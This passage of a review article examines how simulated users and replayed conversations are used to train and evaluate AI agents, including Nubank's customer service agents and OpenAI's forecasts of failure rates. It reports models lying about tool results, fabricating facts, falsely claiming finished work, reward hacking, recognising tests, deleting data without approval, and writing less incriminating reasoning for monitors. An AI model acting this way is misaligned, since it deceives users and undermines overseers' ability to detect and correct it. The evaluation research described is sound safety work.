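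It also needs enough cases. Suh and colleagues drew on about 18,600 held-out conversations. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 34 shopping tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One agent was trained with gpt-oss-20b as the simulated customer and another with gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other when tested with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the two agents did equally well when tested with the larger simulator, and the agent trained with the larger simulator did 3 points better when tested with the smaller one. All these differences were small enough to be noise, and each agent had only one training run. A developer who had stopped after four passes could have mistaken the differences for evidence that the agents had overfitted to their simulators.

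### Simulators built for training

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) at Meta built a simulator for training agents. They first trained a nine-billion-parameter model to predict what people wrote in 21 million examples from human conversations. They then had a language model analyse 2,155 conversations in which users had reported what they were thinking. It extracted 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements late or refusing to answer a question. They used reinforcement learning to train the simulator to behave in these ways during customer service conversations.

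This comes closer to edge-case training, but the simulator's own reward gives only 10% of its weight to staying consistent with the facts of the case, so a simulated customer could score well while contradicting its own records. Showing the chosen behaviour counts for 40%, good timing for 30% and sounding natural for 20%.

The researchers froze their purpose-built simulator, then trained one agent with it as the user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents with nine other simulators in eight environments, three of them not used in training. The agent trained with the purpose-built simulator did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Another version, which scored 31.1, was trained with the help of a model that turned the simulated user's private thoughts into advice about each of the agent's replies.

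These results fit with those of Suh and colleagues and extend the comparison to a far more capable role-player. But the trained agents were not tested with people. Basic role-play also raised scores with unfamiliar simulators without helping real users, so a 3.4-point gain of this kind is only suggestive. The two training simulators also differed in too many ways to show whether the 13 difficult behaviours caused the gain.

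Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the eight environments in *UserRL*, did test their trained models on people, in what they call "only a preliminary test". Five doctoral students in computer science played two guessing games with the models. In one, the model had to work out what the user was thinking of. Both the larger and the smaller model solved 32 of 41 games with the students. With GPT-4o as the user, the larger model solved 23 and the smaller one 25. The models may have done better with the students because the students sometimes gave hints, while GPT-4o answered only yes, no or maybe. The students didn't play with an untrained model, so the results can't show whether training helped.

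Better simulators might also supply the reward for training assistants. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on WildChat to write a private rating of the assistant before each message. Users often don't express in their messages how satisfied they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled their reactions and found criticism in 14% of turns, praise in 1% and neither in the rest. Using the simulators' ratings as the reward produced assistants about as good as those trained with separate judges, with less than half the computation. However, the simulators learned to rate from Gemini's guesses about what users thought, so an assistant could learn to get high ratings without satisfying users.

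### Practice with unclear customers

The main experiment by Bao and colleagues tests more directly whether practising on a difficulty makes an agent better at handling it. After a simulated customer wrote a message, a program replaced some of its sentences with "[inaudible]" without telling the customer. For example, a bank customer might write that a card never arrived and that they had already ordered another, but the agent would see only the first half.

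The researchers trained one agent on complete messages and another on messages in which each sentence had a 40% chance of being deleted. Both agents were based on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and trained with ordinary GRPO. The table gives success rates on the shopping tasks and on travel and restaurant booking tasks.

| Messages in training | Shopping, complete | Shopping, 40% missing | Booking, complete | Booking, 40% missing |
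|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training on incomplete messages made the agent no better at handling them than training on complete ones. It may also have made the agent worse at shopping tasks, where agents trained on incomplete messages did worse in 22 of 24 comparisons across different stages of training and amounts of missing text.

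Asking more questions didn't solve the problem either, because the agent had to ask about the gaps that mattered. Telling it to ask customers to repeat themselves made it do so about five times as often after a gap but didn't raise its success rate. When the researchers restored the missing text in 150 booking conversations, the score rose by 11.0 points. Asking once where the text was missing recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 conversations where a later check confirmed that an important detail was missing. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

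Ordinary GRPO is poorly suited to teaching this because it gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage. A useful question about a missing date gets no more credit than a pointless search two turns later. The researchers instead have the agent privately note what the task requires, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares replies from different conversations that reached the same situation.

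With this method, the agent trained on incomplete messages succeeded in 81.5% of booking tasks with 40% of the sentences missing, compared with 74.8% under ordinary GRPO. An agent trained by the new method on complete messages reached 80.8%, so almost all of the improvement came from the new training method rather than from practice on incomplete messages. That practice helped a model half the size more, adding 3.9 points. All the customers in these tests were simulated, and gaps in their messages were marked "[inaudible]", whereas real customers don't mark what they leave out.

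Training on complete messages also made the agent more likely to act without confirmation, a problem its success rate didn't reveal. In the shopping tasks, the agent is supposed to get the customer's agreement before changing an order. When the customer's "yes" was missing, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final state of the database, and these simulated customers had agreed to the change, so skipping the confirmation didn't lower the agent's reward. If a real customer's missing reply was "no", the agent would be making a change the customer had refused.

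## Nubank: choosing customer service agents in simulation before live tests

Most of the experiments on simulated users so far relied on benchmarks or paid participants, but Nubank tests its agents on real customers after screening them in simulation. Alcobaça and colleagues, two of whom work for the company that makes the simulator, describe the results for two agents. Card Delivery tells customers where their card is and can order a replacement. Its successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of card requests. The bank improved both agents by changing their prompts (the model's written instructions), tools and underlying models, but didn't train any model on failures from the simulator.

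### How a candidate reaches customers

The developers start each round by predicting what a change will do and deciding what result would count as success. They simulate conversations with the current agent and then with the candidate, keeping the simulator's settings and the mix of requests the same. Language models judge both sets of conversations. If the candidate meets the criterion, it can go to a live A/B test. If not, the developers revise it and compare it with the same current agent again.

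With Card Management, the developers wanted the agent to stop handing customers to a human when it could have helped them itself. They tried five versions, all on GPT-5.2:

| Version | What the developers did | Unnecessary transfers in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Started from Card Delivery's prompts and tools | 22.4% |
| V2 | Revised V1's prompt and tool rules by hand | 34.0% |
| V3 | Put V1's prompt and tools into a different architecture | 28.8% |
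| V4 | Revised V3's prompt and tool rules by hand | 34.0% |
| V5 | Returned to V1's architecture and revised the prompt using simulated examples | 16.0% |

Three of the four attempts to improve on V1 did worse than V1 in simulation, including both manual revisions. If the simulated rates are roughly right, screening spared customers those three versions. V5's advantage over V1 is less certain. If each rate comes from 250 conversations, as in the bank's tests of Card Delivery, a difference of 6.4 points would occur by chance about 7% of the time. V5 was also the best of several attempts, which makes a chance difference more likely.

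The simulator, Snowglobe, needs only a description of the agent and its tools, though developers can also give it past conversations. It creates simulated customers, each with a goal, a way of writing and some account details. *Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026), presented at a conference, gives the example of a designer who is ordering her first credit card and writes curt, one-line messages. Her invented address and card number stay the same throughout the conversation.

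Snowglobe has no database, so when the agent looks up a delivery, the model playing the customer also makes up the tool's answer, following rules meant to keep it consistent with earlier answers. Some failures may therefore come from the simulator rather than the agent. Alcobaça and colleagues note that this setup leaves delays, lasting changes to records and side effects untested, so it probably wouldn't reveal a duplicate order caused by records that update slowly.

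### Simulated and real conversations

To check the simulator, the researchers took 8,000 real Card Delivery conversations. They used half to set it up and kept the other half, 1,000 from each of four deployed versions, for comparison. They then simulated 250 conversations with each version.

| Customer's side of the conversation | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of words | 19 | 111 |
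| At most 50 words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| At least 200 words | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of messages | 3 | 6 |
| At most two messages | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| At least eight messages | 10.6% | 25.2% |

Simulated customers write almost six times as much as real ones, a larger difference than the τ-bench studies would suggest. A quarter of simulated conversations reached an eight-message limit, while a quarter of real customers wrote only once. The agent then has one chance to help someone who has said very little, and Snowglobe produces few conversations like that.

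Seven of the bank's experts also tried to tell 50 real conversations from 50 simulated ones, without seeing the agent's tool calls. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall. Even when they were right, their confidence was only about 3 out of 5. A rule that calls a conversation simulated if the customer writes more than 50 words could have done better, with about 83% correct, going by the figures for all four versions.

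Text similarity is also a fairly easy test to pass. Snowglobe's conversations resembled real card conversations more than they resembled real conversations about other topics. Conversations from a much simpler simulator did too, yet that simulator was useless for ranking the four versions. The researchers built it for comparison, using one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to play the customer and another to make up the tool results.

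### What four versions can prove

Long-winded customers don't matter much for screening agents if the better agents still score higher. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data and whether its replies were concise. The table shows the average failure rate across the five points.

| Version | Main features | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
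|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Looks up deliveries; GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| V2 | Selects cards, prevents recent duplicates; GPT-4.1 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| V3 | New rules for routing and concise replies; GPT-5.1 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| V4 | Looks up and changes addresses; GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

The Pearson correlation between the Snowglobe and real failure rates is 0.74. This measures how close the points come to a straight line, from −1 to 1. Kendall's τ, which looks only at the order, is 0.67. Four versions make six pairs, and Snowglobe puts five of them in the right order and one (V1 and V3) in the wrong order:

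τ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

The simpler simulator scored −0.09 and −0.33, and ranked the best version last.

Alcobaça and colleagues call the Snowglobe correlation high, which it is, but four points can't establish much. The usual test asks how often a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would appear if the two sets of scores were unrelated. With exactly four points, the answer has a very simple form:

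p = 1 − |r| = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26

So it would happen about one time in four. To get below the conventional threshold of 0.05, the correlation would have to exceed 0.95.

The ranking is similarly weak evidence. Snowglobe's order differs from the real one by a single swap of neighbours. Of the 24 possible orders of four versions, three are that close and one matches exactly, so a random order would agree at least this well 4 times in 24, or 17% of the time. Even a perfect match would have a 1 in 24 chance of occurring by luck.

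Simulating more conversations wouldn't fix this. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the Snowglobe conversations, V2 came out worst every time and V4 came out best 97% of the time, so there is little doubt which of these four versions Snowglobe ranks best and worst. It's still uncertain whether Snowglobe will rank the next version correctly, and only testing more versions can settle that. Nubank had ten versions from the Card Delivery project, and the same correlation across all ten would have a p-value of about 0.015.

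The sizes of the differences are also unreliable. From V1 to V4, the failure rate fell by 2.8 points in simulation and 11.1 points with real customers, a transfer ratio of about 4. From V1 to V2, it rose by 22.5 points in simulation and 2.9 points with real customers, a ratio of 0.13. The ratio of 4 is rough because each simulated rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, but the two ratios differ too much for a developer to use these results to predict a live change from a simulated one.

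V3 is the most worrying case for screening. It failed 4.5 points less often than V1 with real customers, but the two were indistinguishable in simulation. A developer who screened V3 against V1 in simulation might therefore have dropped it.

V2 did worst both in simulation and with customers, but its check for duplicate cards may still have worked. V2 also gained the ability to select cards, which could have lowered its scores. The published scores don't count duplicates separately, so nobody outside the bank can tell whether duplicates became rarer.

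All these scores also depend on the automated judge. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, an earlier account of the same card agent, compared the judge's decisions with those of three analysts. On the four points reported, the judge matched the analysts' majority view between 73% and 89% of the time, and was least accurate on whether the agent had checked the delivery data. Because the same judge scored both real and simulated conversations, a bias such as favouring one version's style could make the two sets of scores agree more than they should.

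### Comparisons with more versions

Gupta and colleagues compared eleven Card Delivery versions, including the original, and report a strong correlation between failure rates before launch and customer satisfaction afterwards, but they give no coefficient. The tests before launch could use real conversations as well as simulated ones, so the result is better evidence for the judge than for the simulator.

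Another difficulty is that simulated scores and live satisfaction did not always improve together across Keeta's six versions. Jiang and colleagues' combined score from simulated conversations rose with every update. Live satisfaction, measured relative to the older model that served customers at the same time, mostly rose too. The correlation works out at 0.71, with a p-value of about 0.11. But the first update raised the simulated score from 93.3 to 94.4, while live satisfaction went from 4.6 to 8.0 points below the older model's. That drop may be noise, because few customers left ratings in the early periods.

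More importantly, Jiang and colleagues promoted a version only if it scored at least as high in simulation as the last promoted version. The scores of promoted versions therefore couldn't fall, so any steady improvement in live satisfaction would look like agreement between simulated scores and live results, whatever caused it. The Nubank comparison has a milder form of the same problem, because the developers dropped low-scoring candidates before launch.

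A better check is to simulate many past experiments whose results are known. Hut and Masoero (2026) did this for 67 marketing tests in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* A language model received the profile of a real customer and decided whether that person would click on each version of an advert. The model got the direction of the effect right in 70% of tests. Always predicting an increase would have been right in 57%. Because the tests were noisy, even a rerun with real customers would have matched the original direction only 69% of the time.

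Hut and Masoero conclude that this seemingly near-perfect performance isn't clear evidence of any signal, because the model tended to predict increases and most of the real effects were increases. Clicking on an advert is very different from having a conversation about a lost card, so this is little evidence about Snowglobe in particular. But it shows that impressive agreement can look weaker when compared with the results of a simple guess. Four versions are too few for that kind of analysis, which 67 tests allow.

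Their simulated effects were also much too large. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) found that simulated effects were too small in headline experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, where uncorrected model outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people. In both studies, adjusting the outputs with data from real people removed most of the error. Nubank could do something similar with its live results, but it would need more versions.

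### The live results

Nubank ran two live tests of agents it had first evaluated in simulation. One compared Card Management with Card Delivery. The other kept Card Management but replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model that the bank can run itself.

| Live test | Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | Self-service | +4.90 points | 4.08 to 5.71 | 27,800 |
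| | Satisfaction | +36.69 points | 32.81 to 40.57 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3.5 against GPT-5.2 | Self-service | +8.82 points | 7.95 to 9.69 | 8,400 |
| | Satisfaction | −1.21 points | −3.97 to 1.55 | 2,300 |

Self-service is the share of sessions that customers complete with the agent without asking for a human. Immediately after the conversation, customers answer a survey question about how likely they are to recommend the service. The satisfaction score is the percentage of enthusiastic answers minus the percentage of negative ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

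The satisfaction intervals look narrow. About 2,000 answers to a survey like this would ordinarily give a margin of five to seven points, not four, unless the analysis adjusted for other information about the customers. A gain of 37 points would still be clear with the wider margin, but the result for Qwen3.5 could then include a drop of several points.

Gupta and colleagues point out that a bank can usually raise an agent's satisfaction score by sending difficult customers straight to humans, at the expense of self-service. That can't explain these results, because satisfaction and self-service both rose with Card Management, and Qwen3.5 kept many more customers in self-service without a detectable loss of satisfaction. Qwen3.5 also cut the 95th-percentile response time by a quarter.

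### What produced the gains

The live tests randomly assigned customers to agents, so there is good evidence that the new agents were better than the old ones on these measures, but it is much harder to say what simulation contributed.

Card Management differs from Card Delivery in the requests it covers, its prompts and its design. Scores in the earlier paper suggest that coverage mattered a lot. Gupta and colleagues found that the best Card Delivery agent scored 10 points below the bank's human experts on satisfaction, and Card Management 1.1 points below. If human experts score about the same on both kinds of request, Card Management should beat Card Delivery by around 9 points, not 37. Customers in the live test may have brought requests that Card Delivery was never built to handle, or the bank may have compared Card Management with a weaker version of Card Delivery.

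The developers chose V5 because it made fewer unnecessary transfers in the simulated tests. Fewer transfers should raise self-service, which did rise by 4.9 points. Satisfaction improved far more, although the simulated tests did not measure it.

The bank could have measured what the simulated rounds added by testing V5 against V1 on customers, since V1 already had the new agent's basic setup and simulation guided everything that came after it. A better test would have given two teams the same amount of time to develop a version, one with the simulator and one without. The published results include neither comparison. Gupta and colleagues list almost the same gains for Card Management, 38.3 points in satisfaction and 4.8 in self-service, but as evidence for their whole method of evaluating agents. If both papers describe the same improvement, simulation is one of several possible causes.

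The Qwen3.5 test is a cleaner comparison because the agent did the same job before and after. To find a replacement for GPT-5.2, the bank tried 29 combinations of model and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Testing them all on customers would have been impractical, and Qwen3.5, the model it chose, did well with them, so this is good evidence that screening in simulation can be useful. But the bank never tried the other combinations on customers, so Qwen3.5 may not have been the best of them.

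Simulation seems to have made development faster, although estimates vary. Alcobaça and colleagues compare 21.2 days per version for ten versions of Card Delivery with 4.4 days per version for five versions of Card Management, a ratio of 4.8. Rajpal and Gupta claim a factor of 20 in the title of their talk. Even 4.8 probably overstates the effect of simulation, because Card Management started with Card Delivery's prompts and tools, and Nubank had put the Card Delivery versions through live tests.

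Much of the time saved comes from running fewer live tests. Rajpal and Gupta describe replacing as many as ten A/B tests a quarter with one, by waiting to launch a candidate until its simulated results look good. They also say the team caught a regression in one agent and a problem with self-service in another before release. The live test exposes a bad candidate that gets through simulation, but nobody finds out if the simulator rejects a good one, as it might have done with V3. Nubank could estimate how often this happens by occasionally sending a rejected but harmless candidate to 1% of customers, the share it already starts new versions with. This would also provide the extra versions needed for the correlation.

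### A regression from the new model

In simulation, Qwen3.5 was better than GPT-5.2 in some ways and dramatically worse in one:

| Failure in simulation | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the details it needs | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Replacing a card correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Status check | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

Alcobaça and colleagues describe the status check only as "information retrieval status". It seems to correspond to the Card Delivery check on whether the agent had consulted the delivery data. If so, the new model often told customers about their cards without properly checking the delivery data, which the old model almost never did.

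Nubank had seen a similar problem before. When it moved Card Delivery from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customer data before answering, because the prompt didn't explicitly require it. Gupta and colleagues restored the lookups by adding one instruction to use the tools first. The GPT-5 version then failed less often than the GPT-4.1 version on every measure except conciseness, and did better with customers.

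The developers also revised Qwen3.5's prompt. Alcobaça and colleagues report that this reduced the status failure rate, which had been 35.2%, but neither the main text nor the appendices give the rate after the revision, in simulation or with customers.

The live test's measures could easily have missed the problem. Suppose the agent tells a customer, without checking, that a card will arrive on Thursday. The customer thanks it and leaves, which counts as self-service. The survey arrives straight away, so the customer may give a high score days before discovering that no card is coming. Self-service could even rise if the agent answers confidently when the old one would have looked up the delivery, found a problem and called in a human.

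Nubank could have used a language model to judge the conversations on both sides of the Qwen3.5 test, as it had already done with thousands of real Card Delivery conversations. If the 8,400 sessions were split evenly, even a rise in status failures from 2.4% to 4% would have been easy to detect.

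## OpenAI: forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

Nubank's simulated customers wrote almost six times as much as its real ones. OpenAI avoids that problem by reusing what real people wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation. The researchers replay past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model, forecast how often it will misbehave, and compare the forecast with how often it does after release.

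### How a replay works

1. The researchers pick real conversations with the current model at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, counts each known kind of failure. The rate it finds is the forecast.
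5. After release, the same grader counts failures in real conversations with the new model.

A bank could do the same by taking a conversation in which a customer complained that a card never arrived, deleting the old agent's answer and letting the new agent reply. If the new agent ordered a duplicate card in 100 of 200,000 replayed conversations, the bank would forecast 50 duplicates per 100,000 conversations. It would also have to reproduce its records as they stood on the day of each conversation, which is the difficult part.

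The replay covers only one reply. The user can't react to it, and any earlier replies come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out conversations that came from business customers, had attached files or used OpenAI's coding agent. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful effects on the user, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty or evasion.

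The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the replay method and registered new ones, which became the main forecasts, on 20 April 2026. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

### What the forecasts got right

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

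| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
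| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 lied about tools, for example by inventing their results, three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the live rate. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the three newer models, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, which treats a rise from 1 to 10 the same as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which for a live rate of 10 would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

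The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any sensible forecast would get that roughly right. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's live rates are used as the forecast instead. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

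It's harder to forecast which failures will become more or less common. The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts covering nine kinds of harmful content, which the company collected because earlier models had handled them badly. Over three changes of model, a live failure rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7.

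Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts got wrong involved extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, replay was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin, with 9 of 10 right compared with 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

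### Last time's rate

A developer can also forecast failure rates with no extra work, by assuming that each failure will be as common as it was with the last model. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would do better than this. Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The score for each failure is

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

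where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures found in N live replies. Lower is better. Errors on common failures cost the most. A forecast for fabricated facts that was 2.5 times too low cost more than one for calculator hacking that was 21 times too low, because fabricated facts were nine times as common.

The average therefore depends heavily on a few categories. Replay would have come out ahead if fabricated facts were excluded, and much further behind without its success at forecasting lying about tools. The forecasts registered before release didn't beat last time's rate either (p = 0.64). The April forecasts initially looked better (p = 0.20), but the researchers then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made last time's rate look less accurate than it was.

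Replay forecast more accurately than last time's rate for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that replay helps most when something changes. They may be right, but the comparison favours replay because choosing the failures that changed guarantees that last time's rate was wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for each of them. Before release, nobody knows which failures those will be. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that replay was right 92% of the time (the 12 out of 13) but didn't mention last time's rate.

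### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which would mean that training caused this failure in real use. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited replayed GPT-5.1 conversations and found that the audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it's a single case, and the failure was unusually common in GPT-5.1.

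For GPT-5.4, the calculator hacking forecast was the worst. Replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, far below GPT-5.2's live rate, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. The model and the users' messages are then the same as in reality, so any difference from the live rate must come from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model, or from chance. This splits the error in two:

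live rate ÷ forecast = (live rate ÷ own replay) × (own replay ÷ forecast)

The first factor measures the error from the environment, and the second measures the error from using conversations with the older model. Suppose the live rate is 30, replaying the new model's own conversations gives 10, and the forecast was 12. The environment lowers the rate by a factor of 3, and the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.2. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5.

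With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight (21 ÷ 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT. They have since corrected this. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search today may return different pages from the same search last month. A model that misuses its browser will probably do so at the live rate only if the simulated browser works like the real one.

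Changes in what users wrote mattered less, but these models followed one another within months and had similar abilities. A model with new abilities may attract requests that no old conversation contains, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to such jumps in ability.

OpenAI has kept using the method but hasn't always been able to check its estimates. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate the new model's failure rates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI couldn't fairly compare those estimates with live rates because it had changed the replay method in the meantime. The replay environment does seem to have improved. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. The replay also found no calculator hacking in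 GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version of the method missed most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

### Failure rates that change without a new model

Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical failure varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The difference between models was larger only for the failures whose rates varied most, roughly the top quarter. This analysis covers the three older models, because the GPT-5.4 data spanned only two weeks.

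Some of the variation may come from OpenAI rather than users, since the company adjusts a model's standing instructions after release. Either way, a failure can become rarer in the weeks after an update for unrelated reasons, which is a problem for any comparison before and after release. The variation also limits how accurate a forecast can be. The researchers drew conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

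### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with real users. To measure this evaluation awareness, the researchers collected GPT-5.2's work from real conversations, replayed conversations and ordinary tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test. Another monitor looked in the model's reasoning for "metagaming", which means thinking about how someone will grade or oversee its work. Williams and colleagues report these rates:

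| Source | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0.84% |

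The judge relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms often involved real users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested while working. The judge identified almost every mathematics test as a test, but GPT-5.2 rarely thought about oversight while solving one. In 26.8% of the tests for scheming, however, its reasoning included an explicit statement that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

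This matters for training as well as testing. A Cursor engineer has said that models recognise fake environments. If an agent can tell when it's in a simulation, training may teach it to behave well only there. Its failure rate would then fall in simulation but stay the same in real use.

### Simulated tools for a coding agent

Replay is much harder for agents. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage the researchers want to forecast.

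They tried it with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, when it ran on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each task, and a tool simulator, also based on GPT-5.4, supplied the results of its tool calls. The simulator had four aids:

- the original transcript, so that a repeated tool call could get the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
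- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge, again based on GPT-5.4, saw the real and the simulated ending of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator can run real code, so it has to make up less than the models in *EnvSimBench* did.

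The researchers had adjusted the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so a new judge might do better. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol served as the judge and picked the simulated ending about 42% of the time, still not far from guessing.

The failure rates were realistic too. OpenAI found that when GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the margin of error of the original rates.

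Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used this method to forecast that the model would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real use showed a rise of similar size. This result is better evidence about agents than the ChatGPT forecasts. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it wasn't a pure forecast.

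OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same test for the next model. On 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged severe actions by GPT-6 Astra 34 times and by GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the comparison is inexact, but the simulated tasks clearly didn't match real traffic on this measure as closely as the replayed chats had matched real ones.

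When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. But some of the drop could come from failures the monitor no longer detects. The monitor judges a model partly by its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Suh and colleagues used to train assistants. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would fail less often 63.9% of the time.

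The forecasts were better than might be expected from conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024 with much older models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking in the replayed conversations was similar to its rate in live use, so the behavior evidently didn't depend on anything new in what people were asking.

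WildChat predicts agents' failures much less accurately. For six kinds of failure involving tools or longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work or lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. In the main study, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

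### Difficult cases as a guide to live rates

The difficult prompts sometimes pointed the wrong way altogether. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe help with violent wrongdoing.

| Model | Difficult prompts | Live, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 |
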